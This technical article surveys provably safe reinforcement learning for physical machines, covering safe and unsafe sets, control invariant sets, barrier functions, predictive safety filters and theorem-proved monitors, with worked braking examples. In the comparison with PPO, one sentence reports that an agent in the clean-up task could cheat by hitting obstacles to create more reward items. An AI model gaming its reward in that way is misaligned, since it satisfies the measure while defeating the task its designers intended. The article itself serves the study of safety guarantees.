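# Safety specifications in provably safe reinforcement learning: safe sets, unsafe sets and temporal logic

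## What does it mean to prove a learning agent safe?

Provably safe reinforcement learning is a field between machine learning and control engineering. A program learns a task by trial and error while a separate verification procedure guarantees that the program meets a formal safety requirement, both during and after training. Researchers work on it mainly for machines whose failures do physical damage, such as cars, drones, ships and robot arms.

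A safety specification formally states which runs of a system are acceptable, where a run is the sequence of states and actions that the system passes through. Engineers usually write the specification as a safe set of states that the system must stay in, an unsafe set that it must never enter, or a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. All three use the same methods for learning and proof.

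### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives the current state, chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that measures how well that step served the task. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, which today is often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

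The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

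*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are the cells of a grid, some of them occupied by buildings, and the actions are the four compass directions. Because the wind blows from the southwest, an attempt to fly north succeeds only with probability p; otherwise the drone ends up one cell further east. In the experiments, the agent receives a reward at the target, a small negative reward for every step, and a penalty for a collision.

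The agent typically starts with no knowledge of T or r, and its network starts from random values. It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has not seen. Without safeguards, it learns to avoid buildings by flying into them. Krasowski (2024) states in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich, that random exploration contradicts a safety guarantee. For this reason, engineers still train agents for physical machines mostly in simulation, which never matches the real world in every detail. Even after training, when the policy stops exploring and takes the action it rates best, that action can be dangerous, particularly in a state the agent never encountered while learning.

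### The model behind the proof

A proof of safety needs a specification and a model of the system. Könighofer and colleagues study shields, which are computed from both and block or replace actions that could lead to a violation. They warn that a shield offers no protection against anything safety-relevant that its model leaves out.

The model does not have to be accurate, but it has to err on the right side. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the main survey of the field, ask for a conformant model, one that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. It may include behaviours that the real system never shows. A common way to build such a model is to write

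s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, w_t), with w_t in W.

Here g is a simple law of motion and w_t is the disturbance, meaning any influence the agent does not choose, such as wind or another driver. The set W must be bounded because, if gusts of any strength are possible, no action is safe against all of them and no proof can cover every case. The formula contains no probabilities because a worst-case proof must cover every possible disturbance, however rare.

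W also accounts for what the modeller doesn't know. Krasowski describes other road users with very crude models, such as a point mass that overestimates what a real car can physically do, because a few recorded trajectories have to represent all cars. The crude model also speeds up verification, but it makes the agent more cautious, since a larger W allows more futures and fewer actions are safe in all of them.

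Whether the model conforms to the real system is partly an empirical question. Engineers can check that the model covers all the behaviour they have recorded, but the system may later behave in ways the model does not cover. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its state correctly, within known noise bounds. If a camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the proof does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the pedestrian. In practice, engineers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else does not count as the agent's violation.

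### The action check and the induction

The main tool in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues is a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if the verification procedure has proved action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function never returns 1 for an unsafe action, but it may return 0 for a safe one because the procedure overestimates the set of states the action could lead to.

A safety check has to look further ahead than the next state. In the part of the grid that Könighofer and colleagues draw in full, the drone can fly north or east, and cell 4A lies directly beside a building. A drone in 4A has not hit anything, but whichever move it makes, the wind can carry it into the building. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the drone enter 4A and then have to reject both moves.

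The check therefore has to ensure that a safe continuation exists. Let V be the set of states that lie in the safe set and have at least one action with φ = 1. Then φ(s, a) = 1 is allowed only if every state that could follow, under every disturbance in W, is again in V. With that condition the safety of the whole run follows by induction:

1. The run starts in a state s₀ in V, so some verified action exists there.
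2. Suppose the system is in V at step t. The agent takes a verified action, and by the condition on φ the next state is in V too, whatever the disturbance does.
3. So the system is in V, and hence in the safe set, at every step. If the episode ends at a fixed time, the last state only has to be in the safe set, since no further action is needed.

This argument does not depend on how the agent chooses among the verified actions. It therefore covers a network with random weights as fully as a trained one, and an engineer can change the learning algorithm without redoing the proof. The agent can explore during training without losing the guarantee, as long as it takes only verified actions. The induction fails if the run begins outside V or if the real system does something that the model excludes.

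The definition appears circular because φ at one state depends on φ at the next. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this. In the first, an engineer computes a control invariant set beforehand. From every state in this set, some action keeps the system inside it under any allowed disturbance, so the check at run time only has to confirm that every state reachable in one step is also in the set. In the second, the procedure predicts all reachable states over a limited horizon, assuming the agent takes the proposed action and then follows a planned sequence of actions. It approves the proposed action if all those states are safe and the prediction either ends in a set already known to be safe or runs to the end of the episode.

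The result is useful only if φ wrongly rejects few safe actions. A car that is only allowed to stay parked at the roadside satisfies many safety specifications, but it can't take anyone anywhere. Ideally φ would verify every safe action, and much of the field's technical work tries to narrow the gap between the verified actions and the safe ones. When φ returns 0, the method removes the action from the agent's options, replaces it, or shifts it to a nearby verified action.

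### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Provably safe reinforcement learning is part of the wider field of safe reinforcement learning, where most work proves nothing about individual runs. Krasowski and colleagues classify safe reinforcement learning methods by how strong an assurance of safety they give.

The weakest kind treats safety as a soft constraint. The designer adds a penalty to the reward, or asks the algorithm to maximise reward subject to a limit on some measure of harm. This needs no model, which makes it attractive where a failure does little harm. But the agent can visit any state while it learns, and may still visit bad ones later. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to ram it, with a penalty for every collision. Without a shield, the agent crashed many times before it learned to avoid collisions. With a shield, it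 never crashed, learned in a fraction of the time and reached a similar reward. In the survey's experiments on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor, standard algorithms without a check still violated the safety limits after their learning had levelled off.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the specification holds with at least a stated probability. For example, Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most some threshold ε. The limit of h steps matters because small risks accumulate. An independent risk of one in a thousand at every step gives a total risk of about 63 per cent over a thousand steps, and the total approaches certainty if the system runs forever. Probabilistic guarantees suit systems whose disturbances have no known bound or whose model comes from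 sampled data.

A hard guarantee is a proof that the specification holds in every run the model allows. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the name "provably safe" for methods that provide this guarantee during both training and operation. Such a guarantee can reduce performance. For example, a car may have to slow down and arrive later when a softer method would let it pass an obstacle at some small risk.

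Passing tests without a violation does not move a method up this scale. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations in tests of a simulated car that drove among walls and pillars behind a safety filter. The filter's fallback policy was learned, on what the paper calls a best-effort basis. The result is good, but it covers only the runs tested, while a hard guarantee would also cover untested runs.

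### Checking actions or checking the finished policy

The induction applies to online verification, where the procedure checks actions at each step for the system's current state. The alternative is to train first and then prove that the finished policy meets the specification from every allowed starting state. Krasowski mentions one such method, by Bastani and others, that converts the trained network into a decision tree and passes the tree to an automatic logic solver.

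Offline verification is appealing because it adds no computation while the machine is moving, but it is mostly infeasible for vehicles. Somebody would have to describe every traffic situation that could arise and verify the policy in all of them, and any later change to the policy would invalidate the proof. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report that one leading family of methods, which propagates sets of states through the network and the equations of motion, has succeeded mostly in small simulated problems. An offline proof also doesn't prevent damage the agent causes while it is learning.

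Online checking avoids the enumeration, but it has to finish before the next action is due. Krasowski acknowledges that her methods assume the computation takes no time. Where states and actions are few and discrete, engineers can compute the verified actions in advance and look them up during the run. This is still online enforcement, since it restricts the agent at every step. Run-time monitoring, as Manganaris and colleagues use the term, is weaker. It checks a running policy for errors and can halt it so a person can step in, but without proof that a safe action remains at that point.

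### Three forms of specification

Krasowski's dissertation names all three forms. With G meaning "at all times", they read:

- G(in safe set): the state always lies in the safe set.
- G(not in unsafe set): the state never lies in the unsafe set.
- G(not Φ): the situation described by the temporal formula Φ never occurs.

For a car following another, the unsafe set might contain every state in which the car is too close to avoid a crash if the leader brakes suddenly, and the safe set every state from which it can still stop in time. Both sets describe the same requirement. Temporal logic can also express rules that depend on the order of events, as many traffic rules do. The induction still applies to safety rules of this kind, provided the state includes the information about the past needed to check them.

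Krasowski found the limits of safe and unsafe sets at urban intersections. Her check for safe crossing kept the car from causing collisions, but the car reached its goal much less often, mainly because it waited until the intersection was certain to be free. The sets did not represent right of way.

Yet the field mostly worked with sets. For their 2023 journal survey, Krasowski and colleagues searched two databases and found 620 papers after removing duplicates. Judging by titles and abstracts, 160 seemed relevant, and after close reading they counted 47 as provably safe. The 47 are not a complete count, because the search only covered papers with "learning" and a word such as "safe" or "shield" in the title, and the survey excluded work that only verifies finished policies. They found little variety in the specifications, which were mainly for stabilisation or for reaching a goal while avoiding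 bad states. Of the 20 earlier approaches in their table of general-purpose methods, only three derive the check from a formula in linear temporal logic.

This was the state of the field in 2023, and a search found no comparable count from 2025 or 2026. Some later papers still use the older forms. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines its shields for "avoid" and "reach-avoid" requirements, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates its software on two tasks, staying off lava and evading a pursuer. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), temporal logic is limited by its continued dependence on hand-designed predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the current state. Manganaris and colleagues give a more general reason for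 preferring simple forms: richer specifications usually make verification scale worse, and they require stronger assumptions about both the environment and the policy.

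## How can an agent be kept inside a safe set?

A car approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its specification is a safe set containing every state in which the distance to the wall is at least zero. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is 10 m here. If the wall is 8 m away, the car is still inside the safe set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

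A planner with a short horizon can miss an unavoidable collision. Full braking for one second covers 7.5 m, so a planner with a one-second horizon finds a collision-free path, even though the car ends it half a metre from the obstacle and still moving at 5 m/s, too fast to stop in time. Pek and Althoff raise this objection in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. They note that common planning algorithms check each state only up to a fixed horizon, although a collision may be unavoidable immediately afterwards. They instead define safety recursively, so that a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state.

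### Control invariant sets

A control invariant set expresses the same recursion. With the law of motion g and the disturbance set W as before, a set C inside the safe set S is control invariant if

for every s in C there is an action a such that g(s, a, w) lies in C for every w in W.

The agent chooses a before it learns w, so the same action has to work for every disturbance in W.

For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/(2b) form a control invariant set C. Full braking keeps the car inside C, because each metre travelled shortens both d and the stopping distance by a metre. The state with 8 m of road and a speed of 10 m/s lies in S but outside C.

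A safe set usually has many control invariant subsets. The states in which the car stands still in front of the wall form one, but a car kept in those states can't drive anywhere. A union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, because in each state the agent can take the action that worked in the original set. So there is a largest control invariant subset, and engineers try to find a set close to it because the agent can explore only inside the set they find. Many papers use the term "safe set" for C instead of S, which obscures the work needed to find C from S.

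### Removing the states that are already lost

The standard computation starts with the whole safe set and repeatedly removes states that have no safe action:

C₀ = S

C_{k+1} = all s in C_k for which some action a keeps g(s, a, w) in C_k for every w in W.

The procedure stops when a round removes no states, which is called a fixed point. The remaining set is control invariant because every state in it has an action that keeps the agent in the set. It is also the largest such set, since no round can remove a state that belongs to a control invariant set.

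A simplified car illustrates the procedure. It has only the speeds 0, 5 and 10 m/s, and each second it either brakes at 5 m/s² or holds its speed. Braking from 10 to 5 m/s covers 7.5 m, and braking from 5 to 0 covers 2.5 m. For each speed, the table gives the shortest distance to the wall, in metres, at which the state is still in the set.

| Speed | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
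|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m/s | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

The state at 8 m and 10 m/s stays in the set after round 1, because braking leads to a state at 0.5 m and 5 m/s, which was in the set at the start. Round 1 removes that successor, so round 2 removes the state at 8 m too. Round 3 changes nothing, and the result matches the braking formula.

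The procedure always ends when there are finitely many states, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The difficulty is the number of states. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million cells for three variables and a trillion for six.

A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the computer has to work with geometric shapes, and the rounds may never end. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) carry out the computation for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They start with the unsafe states instead, and in each round they add every state from which, whatever the action, some disturbance can push the system into the states already collected. They call the collected states unrecoverable, and the remaining states form the invariant set. If the matrix that describes how the system moves on its own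 is invertible, each round produces a finite union of polytopes, which are convex shapes with flat faces.

Stopping early is unsafe because the set may still be too large. After k rounds, it contains the states from which a controller can stay safe for k steps, but staying safe for k + 1 steps may be impossible from some of them. Li and colleagues used ten rounds with steps of half a second, so their guarantee covers only five seconds unless the sets had stopped changing by then, in which case it has no time limit.

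For nonlinear systems, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis does the corresponding computation in continuous time and can handle sets of any shape. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper, call it infeasible for more than four. A less demanding approach is to compute a smaller invariant set with a convenient shape. Krasowski and colleagues did this for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, using a method that Schäfer and others published in 2023.

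That method describes the set as a zonotope, a polytope built by adding line segments to a centre point. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same shape. It replaces the nonlinear dynamics around the current state with a linear model plus a disturbance large enough to cover the error. Zonotopes take little memory, and a linear model maps one zonotope to another, but checking exactly whether one lies inside another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Walter and colleagues therefore use a test based on linear optimisation, which never accepts a set that sticks out but may reject one that fits. Krasowski and colleagues convert the invariant set into a list of flat boundaries, which makes each later check easy, but they report that the conversion takes too much computation for systems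 with many more variables.

### Checking one step ahead

Once C is available, checking an action is quick. Suppose the car is 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a decision step of half a second. In that time the car covers

10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m

and reaches 11 m/s, from which it needs another 12.1 m to stop. The manoeuvre needs 17.35 m in total, so the check approves it at 18 m and rejects it at 17 m. Holding the speed needs only 15 m. At 18 m the check would approve any acceleration up to about 2.5 m/s².

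Li and colleagues also use the check to correct the agent. At each step, an optimiser searches for the acceptable action closest to the agent's proposal. Because the unrecoverable region has gaps and corners, the problem includes yes-or-no choices about which side of each polytope to pass, which make it harder to solve than a smooth problem.

The method was tested in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a steady gap. The state consisted of the gap, the speed difference and the car's own speed. The specification kept the headway, the time the car needs to cover the gap, between one and two seconds, with a modified rule at low speed. The initial controller aimed at 2.5 seconds, outside the permitted range, so ordinary reinforcement learning broke the rule often at first and occasionally even after training. With the check in place, the car never broke the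 rule in 20 repeated experiments and learned faster. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds on a desktop computer, well within the half-second step, although training took longer overall.

Li and colleagues modelled the leading car's acceleration as a disturbance between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², limits they took from a standard record of city driving. The proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder than that, for example to avoid a child on the road. Covering that case would require longer gaps between the cars.

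### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a smooth function h of the state, which the engineer chooses to be positive inside an invariant set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Provided the gradient of h is never zero on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point on the edge. A controller that followed only this rule could ignore the danger until the last instant. Some later methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is too strict because the car could then never use up any of its margin. The modern condition lies in between:

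dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and cannot fall at all on it. If α(h) equals h per second, h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is never zero on the set's boundary, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α. So in continuous time, under these assumptions, a set is control invariant exactly when h is a barrier function for it.

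They can still permit different actions. For the car,

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)a,

which is −10 − 2a at 10 m/s. With the wall 18 m away, h is 8 m. If α(h) is h per second, the condition reads −10 − 2a ≥ −8, so a can be at most −1 m/s². The car has to brake gently in the very state where the one-step check allows it to accelerate at 2 m/s². To hold its speed it needs 20 m of free road, compared with 15 m under the one-step check.

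The specification, the car and the invariant set are the same in both cases, so the stricter limit comes entirely from α, which the engineer chooses. With α(h) = 1.75h, the limit at 18 m rises to +2 m/s². It is therefore hard to judge from a single experiment how cautious a safety method is, because part of the caution may come from one setting.

Raising α further causes a timing problem. With α(h) = 2h, the condition allows 3 m/s² at 18 m. This is safe if the controller recalculates continuously, but a car that holds 3 m/s² for half a second needs 18.6 m to stop. The proof for barrier functions applies to continuous time, so a digital controller needs an extra margin for the interval between decisions. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to work in discrete time from the start.

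At run time the filter looks for the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the condition. This is fast for control-affine systems, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ds/dt = m(s) + b(s)a.

Here m(s) is the motion without any control input and b(s) is the effect of the action. The condition is then linear in a, and the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. If there is one condition and the actions have no limits, a formula gives the answer directly. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant by Cheng and others in which a neural network learns to predict the filter's corrections. The action is often already safe after the network adjusts it, in which case no optimisation is needed.

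The hard part is finding h. For the car, the distance d alone does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have no action to correct. A badly chosen h may also require stronger braking than the brakes can deliver. The formula with the stopping distance avoids both problems. Under full braking h stays constant, so every state in the set has at least one permitted action.

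More complicated machines have no such simple formula. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to construct a barrier function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2025, Walter and colleagues still described finding a barrier function as difficult. They used reachability analysis instead, citing this difficulty and the handling of uncertainty. They also mention barrier functions that rely on training, for systems that are not control-affine.

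According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a controller built for a disturbance-free model keeps a somewhat larger set invariant when disturbances occur, so the state may leave the original set by a limited amount. Outside the original set, h is negative, so the condition forces h to rise and the controller steers the system back. Such a controller gives a hard guarantee only if the larger set still lies within the specification. Otherwise, the engineer has to include the worst disturbance in the condition, which makes the filter more conservative.

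### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set in advance, called the terminal set. At every step, it searches for a plan that leads into this set. For the car, the terminal set can be all states where the car is stopped in front of the wall.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents such a filter for reinforcement learning. When the agent proposes an action, the filter solves an optimisation problem over the next N steps. It considers the action sequences that keep every predicted state within the limits and end in the terminal set, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. The machine carries out only that first action, and the filter then plans again from the new state. If the proposal can begin a valid plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

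Suppose the car from the earlier example is again 18 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with half-second steps. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After that step the car needs 2.2 seconds of braking, so a six-step plan is long enough, and the car stops with about half a metre to spare. The filter therefore approves the action. With a four-step horizon, the filter would reject it, because stopping from 10 m/s already takes two seconds of full braking. The four-step filter would brake at full force even if the wall were a kilometre away, because no other plan stops the car within four steps. A larger terminal set or a longer horizon removes this excess caution, but the larger set requires more preparation and the longer horizon requires more computation at each step.

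If the optimiser finds no new plan, the system can follow the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set if the model is correct. Wabersich and Zeilinger do this by solving the problem again with a shorter horizon. Once the old plan has run out, a controller designed in advance for the terminal set takes over. For the car, this controller keeps the brake on. By the same induction as before, a safe continuation exists at every step.

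The method applies to nonlinear systems, and the terminal set can be a small region around a state where the machine naturally rests. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that keeping a system safe is generally simpler than controlling it well, so it makes sense to leave performance to the learning algorithm. The same filter could also overrule a human, such as a learner driver.

The filter's guarantee becomes probabilistic when the model comes from data. The filter plans with an average predicted path and surrounds it with a tube that grows with each predicted step and contains the true path with the required probability. It tightens the limits along the planned path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. The demonstration used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the upright position, with initial data only from around the lowest point. According to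 Krasowski and colleagues, this type of filter can give a hard guarantee if the model is deterministic apart from a bounded disturbance.

In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that a small model error can leave the filter without any valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Their proof combines the planner with a barrier function at the end of the horizon. The system may still violate the original limits before it recovers.

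The main drawback is having to solve an optimisation problem during operation. Krasowski and colleagues report that planning methods of this kind are often limited to linear models when they must also account for disturbances and the machine moves fast. They cite a 2014 paper for this, so newer solvers and processors may do better. In their own experiments with a simpler optimisation-based correction, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution, and they advise keeping a backup controller ready.

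### Proving an invariant with differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic approaches the task as a theorem to prove. It is a language for hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while the physical world moves continuously in between. The engineer writes both parts as a short program and states a theorem about it:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here init describes the starting states, ctrl the choices open to the controller, and plant the differential equations of the physical system. The star means that the program repeats ctrl and plant any number of times. The square brackets mean that safe holds in every state the program can reach. For a car that makes a decision at least every T seconds, the four parts could be:

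- init: d ≥ v²/(2b).
- ctrl: brake with deceleration b, or choose any acceleration a ≥ 0 for which d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).
- plant: d′ = −v and v′ = a, for at most T seconds and only while v ≥ 0.
- safe: d ≥ 0.

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats. Here it is again d ≥ v²/(2b). The engineer has to show that it holds at the start, that it implies d ≥ 0, and that one round of ctrl and plant preserves it. With b = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², the rule in ctrl again gives 17.35 m.

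Unlike in the numerical methods, b and T remain symbols, so a single proof covers every car of this type, whatever its brakes and reaction time. The proof also covers every moment between two decisions. KeYmaera X, a theorem-proving program, checks the reasoning and can find some proofs automatically.

Tools then turn the theorem into monitors, which are tests that run while the machine operates. The controller monitor tests whether ctrl allows a proposed action. The model monitor compares what happened with what plant predicts. If the car 18 m from the wall accelerates as planned, it should be 12.75 m away half a second later. A reading of 12 m would mean that the model is wrong, provided the difference is larger than the known sensor error.

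The other methods in this section have no built-in equivalent of the model monitor, although engineers could add one. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used both monitors with a learning agent in a simulated cruise-control task. While the model matches reality, the agent chooses only among verified actions as it learns. After a mismatch, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes correctly. The proof does not cover that period, so the monitor detects that the guarantee has been lost but does not restore it.

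*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same two researchers, addresses this weakness by giving the agent several models. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the agent remains safe if at least one of the models is correct at all times. This condition is easier to meet than requiring a single model to be correct, but someone still has to supply the candidate models. The paper introduces updates that change a model while preserving the verification.

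Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to agents that see only images. Before the agent started to learn, they trained an object detector to locate whatever matters for safety. In practice they needed one picture of each object and one background, which they combined into artificial training images. The controller monitor uses the detected positions and allows for errors up to a fixed size. When it rejects an action, the system picks a safe action at random. The agent learns from the full image, so the detector need not recognise objects that affect only the reward.

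They compared this with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in four simulated tasks. In the clean-up task, the agent could cheat by hitting obstacles, which created more items to collect for reward.

| Task | Unsafe events in training, PPO | Unsafe events, with monitor | Reward, PPO | Reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
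| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean-up | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The monitor eliminated unsafe events with almost no loss of reward, and in cruise control the reward nearly doubled. In the goal and clean-up tasks, neither agent learned to perform well. The proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds the fixed limit. This is easy to satisfy with the simple graphics of these tasks, but with real cameras, rain, glare and unfamiliar objects can make detection harder.

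Differential dynamic logic can describe nonlinear motion and decisions of almost any form. The effort it requires is mainly human, since an expert has to write the model and often has to find the invariant. Running the monitor takes little computation, and for the car it only requires evaluating one inequality. The applications to reinforcement learning that Krasowski and colleagues list all use a small number of discrete actions and simple tasks such as cruise control and grid worlds, so they give little evidence about machines with many joints or many continuous controls.

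### What containment describes well

A safe set suits fixed limits. A robot arm must not exceed its maximum torque, a power grid has to keep its voltage within a band, and a pendulum should stay close to upright. The engineer can compute the invariant set or find the barrier function once and use it for the life of the system.

Stabilising a pendulum requires it to stay near the upright position, which is a safety property, and eventually settle there. The safe set alone can't ensure that it settles, because a pendulum that swings within the set's limits forever also meets the safety condition. Ames and colleagues classify settling as a liveness property and handle it with a separate function that has to decrease towards the target. A controller can combine the two conditions in one optimisation problem.

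Moving obstacles are hard to handle in this form. For a single leading car, Li and colleagues needed three state variables. Ten other road users, each with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, would add forty variables, far too many for the fixed-point computation. Also, if the disturbance set allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, one of them can always ram a parked car, so no control invariant set exists. The engineer therefore has to assume limits on their behaviour, for example that they obey certain traffic rules.

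Even with such assumptions, the safe states depend on where the others could be at each moment. Krasowski and colleagues report that barrier functions are particularly hard to find when obstacles move. They add that a predictive filter's terminal set may have to change with time, and they know of no simple way to allow this while preserving the induction. Pek and Althoff start from a state that remains safe under the traffic rules, in which the car stands still at a proper distance behind a stopped vehicle. They then work backwards to the earlier states from which the car can reach this standstill without a collision, which gives a separate safe set for each point in time.

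## Does avoiding unsafe sets say anything different?

As a statement about runs, no. Let S be the safe set and let U be its complement, so that every state lies in exactly one of the two. If a run is in S at every moment, it is never in U. If it is never in U, it is in S at every moment. In symbols,

s_t ∈ S for all t, exactly when there is no t with s_t ∈ U.

The two specifications accept the same runs, so the same policies satisfy them. This is true for any model, whether its states are discrete or continuous. It is also true for sets that change with time, provided U_t is the complement of S_t at every t.

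The equivalence extends to the sets that engineers compute from S and U. The complement of the largest control invariant subset of S is the set of states from which no policy can guarantee avoiding U, so computing either set gives the other.

### What changes in practice

The first difference is that any state the engineer forgets to include is forbidden under a safe set but allowed under an unsafe set. Leaving a corridor out of S means the robot can't use that route, while leaving a pillar out of U can lead to a collision. The two specifications are equivalent only if S and U are complements.

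The choice also depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. The engineer can look up a motor's torque limit in the data sheet, but a car may not detect a parked van until it has turned the corner. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) tested a small race car that built its unsafe sets while driving. The car scanned its surroundings with a laser and enclosed the measured points in polytopes.

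When a set is uncertain, the engineer has to make the safe set S smaller or the unsafe set U larger, which is the same correction. If a pillar stands between 20 and 21 m along a track and the scanner is accurate to 0.1 m, the unsafe interval becomes 19.9 to 21.1 m, and the safe set loses 0.1 m on each side of the pillar.

To check an action, the procedure computes a set R that contains every state the action could lead to. It can then test whether R lies inside S or whether R intersects U. The two tests always agree, but the amount of computation depends on the shapes of the sets. A robot in a convex room has to be on the inner side of every wall, and an optimiser handles these simultaneous conditions easily. A robot avoiding a box has to be left of it, or right of it, or in front of it, or behind it, and each "or" adds a yes-or-no choice to the optimisation problem.

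Avoidance has an advantage when there are many obstacles, because the procedure can test R against each one separately. The free space between the obstacles is usually a union of many convex pieces, and R may lie partly in one piece and partly in the next. Testing whether R fits inside each piece separately would then reject a safe action.

### Why a finite horizon needs a safe ending

Control invariance covers all future time, whereas engineers usually check avoidance only over a limited prediction horizon. Suppose the agent has a plan that avoids U for the next ten steps. After the first step, nine safe steps remain. The check doesn't prove that a new ten-step plan exists, so the guarantee can run out while the agent is still moving.

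The planner with the one-second horizon in the braking example failed in this way.

The gap closes if every approved plan ends in a control invariant set, as in the predictive filters described earlier. A fail-safe controller also closes it, provided the controller has been verified from the state in which it takes over.

Kochdumper and colleagues state that their basic method guarantees safety only up to its horizon. They suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end with the machine stopped in a safe place.

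### Following the system forwards

Forward reachability analysis starts from the machine's current state and computes where it could go. Suppose a car's centre is at 0 ± 0.1 m and its speed is 10 ± 0.2 m/s. The plan is to hold the speed, but wind and slope can change the acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way.

| Time | Possible positions of the centre | Possible speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −0.1 to 0.1 m | 9.8 to 10.2 m/s |
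| 1 s | 9.45 to 10.55 m | 9.3 to 10.7 m/s |
| 2 s | 18.5 to 21.5 m | 8.8 to 11.2 m/s |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the measured state and add the largest possible measurement error. This gives the starting set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system could reach during the next short time interval, under every allowed disturbance.
3. Enlarge the set by the dimensions of the machine. For a car 4.5 m long, this adds 2.25 m at each end.
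4. Intersect the result with the unsafe sets for the same interval. If they overlap, reject the plan.
5. Use the states at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and repeat until the horizon.

The second step has to cover the whole interval from one to two seconds, because a check at only those two times would find the car near 10 m and near 20 m and miss a narrow post at 15 m. Including the car's length, the space it could occupy during that interval runs from 7.2 to 23.75 m.

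For linear systems and zonotopes, each step multiplies the set by a matrix and adds line segments for the disturbance. Nonlinear motion bends the sets, so Kochdumper and colleagues approximate the law of motion with a polynomial and add an error set large enough to cover the difference. They store the resulting sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved and non-convex.

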